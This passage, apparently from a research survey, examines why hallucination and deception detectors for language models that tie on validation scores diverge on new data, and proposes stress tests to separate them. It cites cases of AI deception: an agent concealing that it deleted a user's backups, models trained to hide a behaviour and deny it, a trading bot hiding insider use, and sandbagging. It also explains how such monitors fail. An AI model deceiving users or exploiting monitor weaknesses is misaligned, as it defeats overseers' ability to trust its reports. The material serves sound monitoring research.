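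### A rule that looks only at the task

Monitor B, which flagged an answer whenever the prompt had a header, closely resembles a rule tested in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025). The paper uses RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. Six language models wrote the answers for three tasks: answering questions from a passage, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured record (data-to-text). The rule flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. On answers from Llama-2-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.712, while three published detectors, one of them in two versions, scored between 0.704 and 0.746.

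The rule works because the tasks have very different hallucination rates. For Llama-2-7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of data-to-text answers, 52% of question-answering answers and 46% of summaries. The gap is wider in the test set. Other figures in the paper imply these counts for its 450 answers:

| Task | Hallucinated | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 |
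| Summarisation | 51 | 99 |
| Total | 226 | 224 |

The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 supported ones (12.1%). For a monitor that outputs only 1 or 0, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these rates, or 0.5 + (0.544 − 0.121)/2 = 0.712. The rule gets this score without checking whether any answer agrees with its source.

A probe could easily learn the same rule. Data-to-text prompts contain JSON records, and Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe that identified those prompts from the model's activations with an AUROC of 1.0. This shows that a probe can learn the shortcut, but not that published detectors use it. Scoring each task separately gives better evidence because it makes the shortcut useless.

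ReDeEP, the highest-scoring of the published detectors, combines measures of how much the model attends to its source and how much it relies on what it learned in training. Its token-level version had an AUROC of 0.732 on the three tasks together, but only 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 (worse than chance) on data-to-text. Dubanowska and colleagues' own linear probe scored 0.795 overall and between 0.638 and 0.690 on the separate tasks, so it detected something besides the task.

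The detectors didn't transfer between datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues applied detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth to answers about passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and got AUROCs from 0.485 to 0.552. The linear probe scored 0.514, compared with 0.686 when they trained it on SQuAD. Detectors trained on SQuAD scored between 0.448 and 0.500 on RAGTruth as a whole. Linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the others, but they reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on their own tasks, which was already close to the chance level of 0.5.

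Pooling the tasks raises the scores of some detectors much more than others. The largest version of the detector in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.894 on the full RAGTruth test set, which covers all six language models. Its scores on the three individual tasks averaged 0.859, so most of its performance didn't depend on telling the tasks apart.

### Structural conflict or underspecification?

The RAGTruth shortcut is a structural conflict in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. The task predicts the label in this collection, so a monitor that checks the source and also uses the task should score higher than one that only checks the source. A developer who ranks monitors by their pooled AUROC therefore rewards the shortcut. The developer can avoid this by comparing monitors within each task, or by changing the data so that the tasks have equal hallucination rates.

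The tie between pooling methods in ProbeDrift is underspecification, and so is the tie among the three probes at 0.63.

But strictly speaking, a failure is underspecified only if at least one of the tied monitors is sound, and ProbeDrift may not have included such a monitor. On short answers from Llama, no trained method scored above 0.35 in the three settings beyond leave-one-out. Token probability did hold up, but it was not one of the tied monitors, since it scored 0.57 in-distribution, 0.06 below the tied probes. This looks more like a structural conflict, in which trained probes gain a small advantage from dataset-specific patterns and lose it elsewhere. The conflict nearly disappears on Gemma, where token probability scored 0.64 and the best trained probe scored 0.66.

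### Detectors that do transfer

Hallucination detectors transfer much better when only the model that wrote the text changes. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five language models to flag fabricated names, dates and citations, using labels from a language model that checked each item by web search. They then tested each probe by running its model on the other models' answers. The probe's AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. Probes also did about as well when trained on text from another model.

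*Grounding Probes* reports similar results for a separate observer model that reads the finished answer. The researchers refitted the probe without any answers from one of RAGTruth's six language models, then tested it on that model's answers. When they also kept the test prompts out of training, the average AUROC fell by 0.003. From three versions of this test, they conclude that leaving a model out lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

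These experiments change only the text and keep the probe with the model whose activations it was trained on. *CHORD* (2026) instead applied three kinds of trained detector directly to the activations of other models of the same size, and their scores dropped almost to chance.

Even detectors that transfer well can tie in-distribution and then diverge on new data. *Grounding Probes* tested probes with four observer models, and their AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. We count them as tied because the study treats a difference of 0.015 as minor. Without retraining, the same four probes ranged from 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions and from 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues. A developer who chose the smallest observer to save computing time, because the RAGTruth scores were so close, could not have known how much AUROC they would lose on dialogue.

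Detectors do not always transfer poorly between datasets. *TriLens* (2026) trained three detectors on each of four benchmarks and tested them on the other three. Its own detector averaged an AUROC of 0.848 on unfamiliar benchmarks, and the others averaged 0.738 and 0.678. The order was the same in-distribution, at 0.907, 0.825 and 0.778, so choosing the detector with the best validation score would have picked the one that transferred best. But these detectors were far from tied, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when validation scores differ by 0.01.

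In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a new probe beat a standard linear probe in most in-distribution tests, but neither transferred robustly when trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on a third. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), by contrast, a detector fitted on trivia questions transferred to reading comprehension with an AUROC of 0.85 for one model and an average of about 0.73 across models.

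### Why studies reach opposite verdicts

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the shift. Linear probes held up in two studies where the kind of answer stayed much the same. *HACK* (2025) changed only the style of prompt that elicited the hallucinations, and the probes came within 5% of their original performance. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on general long answers and found that they did as well on medical answers. For the smaller of their two main models, the AUROC was 0.854 on the general answers and 0.856 on the medical ones.

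The direction of the shift also matters. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on long answers had an AUROC on short answers less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short answers. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. Developers may train on short answers because they are easier to label, but the probe is then least reliable on long answers, which people most often want to check.

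The measure of correctness can also change how robust a detector looks. Stacey and colleagues trained the middle-layer SAPLMA probe on one dataset from a different task, then tested it on short answers from Llama. The probe kept 51% of its in-distribution PRR when AlignScore judged the answers and 66% when GPT-5 did. To check the measures, one of the researchers compared pairs of answers without seeing the scores. On news summaries, agreement with the researcher was 0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for GPT-5, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 50 pairs per dataset, the margins of error overlap widely, but the check gives some reason to prefer GPT-5 for judging long answers.

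Even without distribution shift, detectors can rank differently depending on what counts as an error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) ranked 45 uncertainty scores on the same 1,959 RAGTruth answers per model, once by how well they detected content that conflicts with the source and once by how well they detected content with no basis in it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 for one language model and 0.61 for another. A developer who needs to catch contradictions could therefore choose the wrong score if they validate the candidates on unsupported additions.

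Two groups have tested the same probes, and their tests differed in all these ways. Stacey and colleagues ran the probes released by Obeso and colleagues on ProbeDrift, where the average PRR was 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. The long-answer score may partly reflect a mismatch in task rather than a complete failure to transfer. Two of the three long-answer datasets consist of summaries, where correctness depends on a source document. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes to catch claims that conflict with facts about the world, and say that the method doesn't explicitly target contradictions of a supplied text.

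The two groups also disagree about TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.965 there for their strongest probe on Llama-3.1-8B, while Stacey and colleagues measured a PRR of 0.37. The scales differ, but a ranking with an AUROC of 0.965 would normally have a PRR far above 0.37. A shift in subject can't explain the gap, because the probes were trained partly on TriviaQA. Stacey and colleagues scored each whole answer as if it were a single name or date. That choice, or another difference in set-up, probably explains much of the gap.

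## Why are deception detectors especially hard to tell apart?

Researchers can check for a hallucination by comparing an answer with a source or a reference answer. To label an answer as deceptive, they also have to decide what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and the transcript may show neither. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. It argues that researchers still lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test a detector for this kind of deception. Developers mostly train detectors on lies that are easy to produce, such as those a model tells when told to lie or to play a dishonest character. Monitors that respond to quite different things can all score perfectly on such data.

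### What makes a statement deceptive?

A model's false statement may be only a trained reflex. If a developer fine-tunes a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. The second explanation is more likely if the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. Researchers can test a language model similarly, by varying the situation and checking whether its behaviour depends on what the other party seems to believe.

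The model may also be role-playing. One scenario in MASK, an honesty benchmark, makes the model a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its ramrod posture and steady voice, then assured the President that the documents were safe. MASK's rule counts that reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. When they asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer.

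A prompt can even change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt had changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was false but honest.

Biologists face similar problems with animals, but they can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in an ordinary conversation it takes no actions that could contradict its words.

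Some researchers therefore aim to detect any statement the model believes is false, whether or not it intends to mislead. This is simpler than detecting deception, but it still requires evidence of what the model believes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with access to the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. When labels are this uncertain, a 0.01 lead in AUROC is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

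### Five features that fit the same lies

Suppose that in every deceptive training example, a model follows an instruction to play a crooked salesman and lies about a product. In every honest example, the same model truthfully answers a geography question with no special instruction. A monitor could separate the two classes perfectly by detecting any one of five features: deception, falsehood, an instruction to lie, role-play or the topic of products. Each new case below has only one of these features, so each of the five possible monitors would flag a different case.

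| New case | Feature present | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that has deleted the user's backups reports only that the disk now has more free space | Deception | Yes |
| The model names the wrong capital of Australia because it learned the wrong one | Falsehood | No |
| The system prompt tells the model to lie about the capital of France, but it answers "Paris" | Instruction to lie | No |
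| The user asks for a pirate's voice, and the model names the right capital in that voice | Role-play | No |
| The model accurately describes a vacuum cleaner | Topic | No |

A developer can remove some of these rivals by balancing the topics and leaving out the characters. To remove the instruction, the developer can compare lies with honest answers the model gave when it was also told to lie. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, built one of its probes this way. Falsehood is harder to separate from deception, because misleading but true statements are much harder to label with confidence than false ones.

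Benchmarks can also directly reward monitors for detecting something other than deception, such as falsehood. EleutherAI quotes a reply that Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from language models, labels as a lie. The model says that Ankara is in Turkey, says that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. Nobody who read the whole reply would be misled, so a monitor that correctly classified it as not deceptive would score lower on this example than one that detected falsehoods.

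Another of EleutherAI's experiments shows how well a monitor can do without any evidence from the reply. The researchers chose 120 trivia questions, of which Gemma 3 27B had answered 60 correctly five times out of five and the other 60 wrongly every time. They gave all 120 the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer, which was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judge models reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a small Qwen model could answer each question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were probably using their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. That works for ordinary trivia, but it could fail if a developer had fine-tuned the suspect model to remove some of its knowledge.

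### An exact tie

If a probe could find what a model believes without any labels, a developer could compare those beliefs with what the model says. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to do this, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS turns each question q into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call the two texts x⁺ and x⁻, and let p be the probability that the probe gives to each being true. Training minimises the sum of two terms over all the pairs:

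L_cons = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_conf = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, pushes one of the probabilities towards 0. Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model besides truth would be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the question can be. Let h(q) be any such feature, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. It could be whether the question mentions an animal. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

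L_cons = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

L_conf = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. Neither term can be negative, so this probe has the lowest possible loss. CCS takes the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) as the probe's answer, and here that average is h. The probe's output therefore indicates whether the question mentions an animal, and its loss is as low as that of a probe that outputs the correct answer.

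There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to answer yes or no to 100 questions, and each corresponds to a probe with zero loss. This is a population tie, and adding questions only increases the number of tied probes. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version of this result for imperfect probes, using a corrected confidence term that treats 0 and 1 alike. Replacing p with 1 − p for both halves of any set of pairs reverses the probe's answers to those questions and leaves the loss unchanged.

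The proof shows that these probes exist, but a linear probe may not be able to represent all of them, and training might still tend to produce probes that track the truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues ran CCS on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, the probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

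A less artificial experiment used a character called Alice, who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer when the text was about a company, but stayed fairly accurate on other topics. The probes again differed only in their random seed. A validation set without any companies could not have separated the probes that gave Alice's answers from those that gave the right ones.

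A probe that Farquhar and colleagues trained with correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so labels can break this kind of tie. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features without labels, by clustering the activations before normalising them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more sophisticated consistency tests will be enough, because a capable model can simulate people's beliefs, which may be as consistent as its own.

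### Probes trained on instructed lies

In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used labels that came from instructions. Cooney, Africa and Irving describe the design and repeat the work in *Did you lie?* (2026). The training data combine system prompts that call for honesty or deception with short factual statements, each cut off five words before its end. The probe learns from the activations at the last five remaining tokens. The cut often removes the words that would make a statement true or false, so the instruction must account for much of the difference between the two classes.

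Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and recall fell to 73.2% when they corrected it. Neither figure shows whether another probe with the same in-distribution score would have done better or worse on the test data.

One probe's performance can also vary widely across the same group's datasets. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of a scenario in which a trading bot hides its use of inside information, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They cite Kirch and colleagues (2026) for the more general warning that a probe can perform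 well in-distribution and be unreliable elsewhere. The AUROC figures cover only one probe, so a comparison of tied probes would be needed to show whether others fail on the same datasets.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) allows broader comparisons because it includes several kinds of lie. In one setting, the system prompt tells the model to deceive the user about a simple fact. In others, the model denies knowing something that could help a user with harmful plans, deliberately picks a wrong answer for such a user, or misdescribes itself. Existing detectors consistently failed on some of these lies, especially when the lie could not be identified from the transcript alone. Those failures don't show whether two detectors that tied on one kind of lie would differ on another.

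Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, come closer to answering that. They trained probes on the instructed lies in Liars' Bench and tested them on the other three kinds. With the most data and access to the most layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on the others. The probes never received the system prompt, but the replies may still have reflected it. On Llama, the probes transferred best to the setting where models misdescribe themselves, in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie.

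Probes that used only counts of each word in the question and reply, not activations, still had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the language model. These probes were probably detecting differences in how the models worded their lies, because word counts are a poor way to check facts and no statement appeared in both the training and test sets.

Adding the first hidden layer raised the AUROC on instructed lies by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added at most 0.01, so a developer could reasonably treat one-layer and multi-layer probes as tied. But when the lie was a deliberately wrong answer, access to hidden layers slightly reduced performance. The best probes used the text and a summary of the token probabilities.

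Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data also kept raising the validation score, AUROC on instructed lies, but slightly lowered the average AUROC on other lies for probes that used hidden layers. This resembles the trade-off that Teney and colleagues found in tissue images, but the losses here averaged only 0.015 to 0.028, and AUROC rose for two combinations of model and lie type. Goyal and colleagues trained 64 probes for each setting but report mainly averages and best scores, which can't show whether individual tied probes changed order.

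### When the order changes

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute provide the clearest evidence that deception detectors with similar scores can swap ranks. They compared the Goldowsky-Dill probe with two other detectors. One uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions put to it after its answer. The other, their own Did-You-Lie probe, uses the model's activations at the token where it answers a question about whether it has just lied.

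The first test used about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, produced under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They had tuned the detectors on similar examples with different prompts and questions, so these results are comparable to validation scores.

The second test used 13 versions of two Qwen models, trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version treated the user as a woman in its written reasoning, so it translated the user's sentence about going to a bakery into French with feminine word endings. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

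| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Did-You-Lie probe ranked last on prompted lies but first on trained ones by balanced accuracy. The unrelated-questions detector fell from first on prompted lies to last on trained ones by AUROC. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of the Goldowsky-Dill probe's on prompted lies, but 0.13 lower on trained lies.

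The threshold accounts for some of the change. Cooney and colleagues set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. The two probes had the same median AUROC on trained lies, so the Did-You-Lie probe's lead in balanced accuracy may come mostly from a more suitable threshold. A different threshold might have raised the Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy.

The detectors also seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues repeated the hidden-gender test with ordinary models that were prompted rather than fine-tuned. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions still had balanced accuracies near chance, so they probably couldn't detect this style of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its loss of accuracy. A developer who had only the results from the fine-tuned models could not have distinguished these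 two weaknesses.

The evidence is thin, because all 13 models came from two closely related ones. It is also biased, because the tests leave out lies that no method can detect. Researchers need some way of detecting a lie to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, which helps explain why a language model that read the reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

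### Would more natural lies help?

Detectors might transfer poorly because they were trained on lies that the monitored model would never tell on its own. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes lie detection as on-policy when the detector is applied to the model's own output. Training text is off-policy if it came from somewhere else, such as a dataset of false statements. A probe trained on off-policy text might learn features that are absent when the model chooses to lie.

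Hopkins and colleagues tested this explanation with on-policy lies from 12 settings. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the kinds of lie and testing on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training on on-policy lies was therefore not enough to make the detectors work on new kinds of lie, though on-policy lies may still be better training data than off-policy ones.

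Surface resemblance between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did, which suggests that the detectors had learned surface features. Training on one task in which models falsely denied an ability helped detectors catch deliberately bad chess moves, where the models also claimed to be less capable than they were. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The researchers did not compare detectors that had performed equally well on familiar kinds of lie.

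In the July contest, EleutherAI's two researchers tried about 290 detectors and found that entries near the top of the leaderboard, a few thousandths of AUROC apart, could behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. This was an observation from their own work, not a controlled comparison, but the contest's baseline detectors show a similar pattern. On lies told by Qwen models in one validation dataset, a language-model judge had an AUROC of 0.964 and a linear probe 0.950. On the other dataset, the probe did better, scoring 0.617 to the judge's 0.526. Each dataset had about 400 transcripts, so chance could explain part of the second gap.

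After the contest, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on a wider range of deception. Each did very well on some datasets but significantly worse than chance on at least one, tending to score lies lower than honest answers. Reversing a probe's scores would fix it on that dataset but make it fail on those where it had worked. During the contest, the researchers had already stopped relying on small leaderboard gains. They assembled 28 test sets with 6,168 examples, ranging from factual lies and kept secrets to agents that concealed their actions, and looked for detectors that performed well across them.

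## How should a stress test be designed to separate tied monitors?

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut needs far fewer cases than EleutherAI's 28 test sets contained. Ten cases are enough to separate monitor A, the document checker, from monitor B, the header detector, although a million more validation examples would leave their overall scores tied.

### A procedure in five steps

1. State the behaviour that the monitor must show.
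2. List the shortcuts that could produce the same validation score.
3. Build cases on which the intended signal and each shortcut lead to different verdicts.
4. Check the labels of those cases.
5. Use one set of cases to choose a monitor and another to report how well it works.

D'Amour and colleagues call the statement in step 1 a contract, a term they take from Jacovi and colleagues (2020). It has to be specific enough for a test to prove it false, so "the monitor detects hallucinations" is too vague. A better contract would be that the monitor flags any answer containing a claim the document doesn't support, however the prompt is laid out. Dubanowska and colleagues advise researchers to look for a rigorous definition of hallucination before designing a detector, and to prefer narrow targets, such as whether the language model knows a given person or place.

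To list the shortcuts, the developer can calculate the failure rate for each source, task, answer length and prompt layout in the training data. Any feature for which that rate varies a lot belongs on the list. The header belongs there because it appeared in the prompts for 90% of hallucinated answers and only 10% of supported ones.

Researchers followed the third step when they built HANS, the test for models that merely check whether two sentences share words. They had noticed that when two sentences in the training data shared many words, one usually followed from the other, so they generated pairs for which this was no longer true. For monitors A and B, the equivalent is to vary the header separately from the label. If the header makes no difference to A, the two monitors classify these shares of cases correctly:

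| | Header | No header |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | A 90%, B 100% | A 90%, B 0% |
| Supported | A 90%, B 0% | A 90%, B 100% |

The useful cases are hallucinated answers without a header and supported answers with one. On ten of these, B is wrong every time and A is right about nine times. Six disagreements that all favour A would be significant at the 5% level in an exact McNemar test (p = 0.03), and A has a 99.8% chance of being right on at least six of the ten. The developer may not have to write new cases, because the original validation set of 1,000 answers included 50 of each kind. The developer would have to write them if every hallucinated answer had a header and no supported answer did.

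If the list has several shortcuts, the developer can assign each one at random, independently of the label. For example, one coin toss determines whether a prompt has the header, and another determines whether the answer is long. Any monitor that uses only these features, in any combination, then has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

Changing a case can also change its correct label. If the developer shortens a document, an answer that it used to support may become a hallucination, so someone has to check the labels again. Random label errors make the monitors look more alike. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a true accuracy gap of 10 points appears as 8. Errors that follow a shortcut are worse. If a language model wrote the labels and tended to mark long answers as hallucinated, a monitor that flags long answers would seem better than it is.

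The fifth step guards against the winner's curse, which is worse for stress tests than for ordinary validation because stress tests are usually small. Suppose a developer tests 100 monitors, all 90% accurate, on 200 cases. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 5 points too high on average.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test. One, the stratified test, splits a standard test set by some feature and scores the monitor within each group. For a hallucination detector on RAGTruth, this means computing a separate AUROC for question answering, summarization and data-to-text.

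The pooled AUROC is a poor substitute because it compares every hallucinated answer with every supported one. The Llama-2-7B test set has 226 × 224 = 50,624 such pairs, and only 13,466 (27%) are from the same task. A monitor can order many of the other pairs correctly just by recognising the task. On answers from the larger Llama-2-13B, Dubanowska and colleagues found that ReDeEP had a pooled AUROC of 0.818 but no more than 0.668 on any single task.

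Splitting the data makes scores noisier because each group is smaller. The data-to-text group for Llama-2-7B has only 27 supported answers, so an AUROC of 0.65 there would have a margin of error of about 0.1.

A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way. The developer can alter the inputs, for instance by adding spelling errors, or collect data from a different source. Stacey and colleagues recommend testing both a near shift and a far one. For example, a near shift can be created by leaving one dataset out of a varied training mixture, and a far shift by training only on a different task.

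Testing only on a near shift can be misleading. On short answers from Llama, one hybrid detector looked robust because its prediction-rejection ratio was 0.58 in-distribution and 0.59 in the leave-one-out test. When trained on a single other question-answering dataset, it scored −0.14.

These experiments use a detector retrained for each test. D'Amour and colleagues found variation between seeds and concluded that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not an architecture or a learning algorithm. Developers should therefore also run the tests on the exact monitor they plan to deploy.

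A contrastive test uses matched cases that differ in one respect. Some changes should not affect the verdict. If the developer adds the header to 100 chat prompts that had none, A's verdicts stay the same, while B's all change from "supported" to "hallucinated". The developer can see this without labeling any answers. But a monitor that never flags anything would also pass, so consistency alone is not enough.

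Other changes should reverse the verdict. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is the capital of France" makes a true sentence false. Dubanowska and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that SAPLMA did no better than chance on negated test sentences. SAPLMA was the probe that did best in ProbeDrift's hardest tests. A probe would behave this way if it had learned to detect statements that are both true and free of negation. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing probes on other rules of logic too. For example, "neither the train nor the bus was late" should get the same score as "the train was not late and the bus was not late".

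Contrastive tests can also reveal differences that an average hides. D'Amour and colleagues tested their kidney-injury models by moving each patient's record to a different time of day and removing blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in random seed both changed many predictions, but one changed far more than the other. Most of the flipped decisions were for different patients or times in the two models.

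### Two cheap controls

The first control is a classifier that can use only surface features, such as word counts, answer length or the type of task. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with such a classifier, after finding that a rule that flagged all data-to-text answers did about as well as published detectors. If a surface classifier matches the monitors on the validation data, the validation score is no evidence that the monitors use anything beyond surface features.

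The developer can use the same kind of classifier to check the stress test. If one trained on the original data beats chance on the new cases, the developer has not removed the shortcut. The developer should also train a second classifier on part of the stress test and score it on the rest. If that one beats chance, the test contains a new surface cue.

The second control is a baseline that needs no training, such as the token-probability score. This score outperformed almost every trained probe on unfamiliar short-answer data but was no better than chance on long answers. If all the tied monitors do worse than the baseline on a stress test, the developer may not want any of them. Stacey and colleagues recommend adding a small neural network trained on middle-layer activations, and Dubanowska and colleagues recommend adding a plain linear probe.

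Many published evaluations lack these comparisons. Of the studies that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 46% had no strong unsupervised baseline, 61% had no strong supervised baseline, and 54% tested only one type of shift. No two studies used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. Stacey and colleagues also recommend reusing existing test sets, testing both short and long answers, and publishing more failures.

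Dubanowska and colleagues add that a detector without trained weights still needs testing on a dataset that its developers did not use to tune it. On Dolly, another collection of answers based on documents, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.62 when its settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth. They also suggest checking whether a detector can identify the wrong part of an answer. Monitor B could not, because nothing in the answer affects its output.

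### Which data should make the choice?

A developer with several datasets also has to decide which ones to use for training, choosing and reporting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared three ways of doing this for image classifiers in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used seven image collections, each divided into domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects. They held out one domain at a time for the final test and trained nine algorithms on the others, with 20 random settings per algorithm. With repeats, they trained 45,900 neural networks. The accuracies in the table are for standard training, which minimises the average error.

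| How to choose | What it assumes | Average accuracy, seven collections | Accuracy, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation: held-out examples from the training domains | New data resemble the training data | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out: train without each training domain in turn and test on it | Training and new domains come from the same wider population of domains | 63.8% | 34.2% |
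| Test-domain validation ("oracle"): labelled examples from the hidden domain, at most 20 looks | The developer already has labelled data from deployment | 68.9% | 58.5% |

Training-domain validation did better than leaving domains out, but most of the difference comes from the coloured digits, a collection in which colour predicts the label differently in each domain. Without that collection, training-domain validation averages 69.5% and leaving domains out averages 68.7%, so the result seems to be only weak evidence against stress tests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't conclude that training-domain validation is the right way to choose a model.

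The coloured digits are also the collection most like the header example. One of the nine algorithms, invariant risk minimisation, tries to learn features whose relationship to the label stays the same across domains. It scored 51.8%, no better than standard training, when the researchers chose its settings by training-domain validation, and 70.2% when they chose them on the test domain. The candidates therefore included much better classifiers, but training-domain validation did not select them. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports that most studies in that field still choose models this way.

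Training-domain validation can't separate tied monitors, because it is the score on which they tie. Leaving out each dataset in turn gives a new score, but developers then retrain on all the datasets and deploy a monitor they haven't tested. Oracle selection needs labels from deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to benchmark algorithms, but a developer who has such labels should use them.

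A fourth option, which avoids some of these problems, is to choose the monitor on a domain used neither for training nor for the final test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) sets aside a domain in this way. In some of its experiments, the shortcut was less reliable in that domain than in the training data but more reliable than in the test data. A monitor developer could choose on a dataset where the header only weakly predicts the label, then report results on one where the header does not predict it at all. A developer who uses several such datasets also needs a rule for combining the scores. *WOODS* (2022) lists the average and the worst domain as possibilities.

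### Labels belong where the monitors disagree

Labels from deployment are expensive, so the developer should label cases that can affect the choice, which are those where the monitors disagree. Suppose monitors A and B classify 100,000 outputs and disagree on 2,000. The developer labels 200 randomly chosen disagreements, and A is right on 130. This suggests that A is right on about 65% of all the disagreements and B on about 35%. The difference is 30% of 2,000, or 600 outputs, so A's accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points higher. The 95% interval for the 65% is 58% to 72%, which corresponds to an accuracy gap of roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points.

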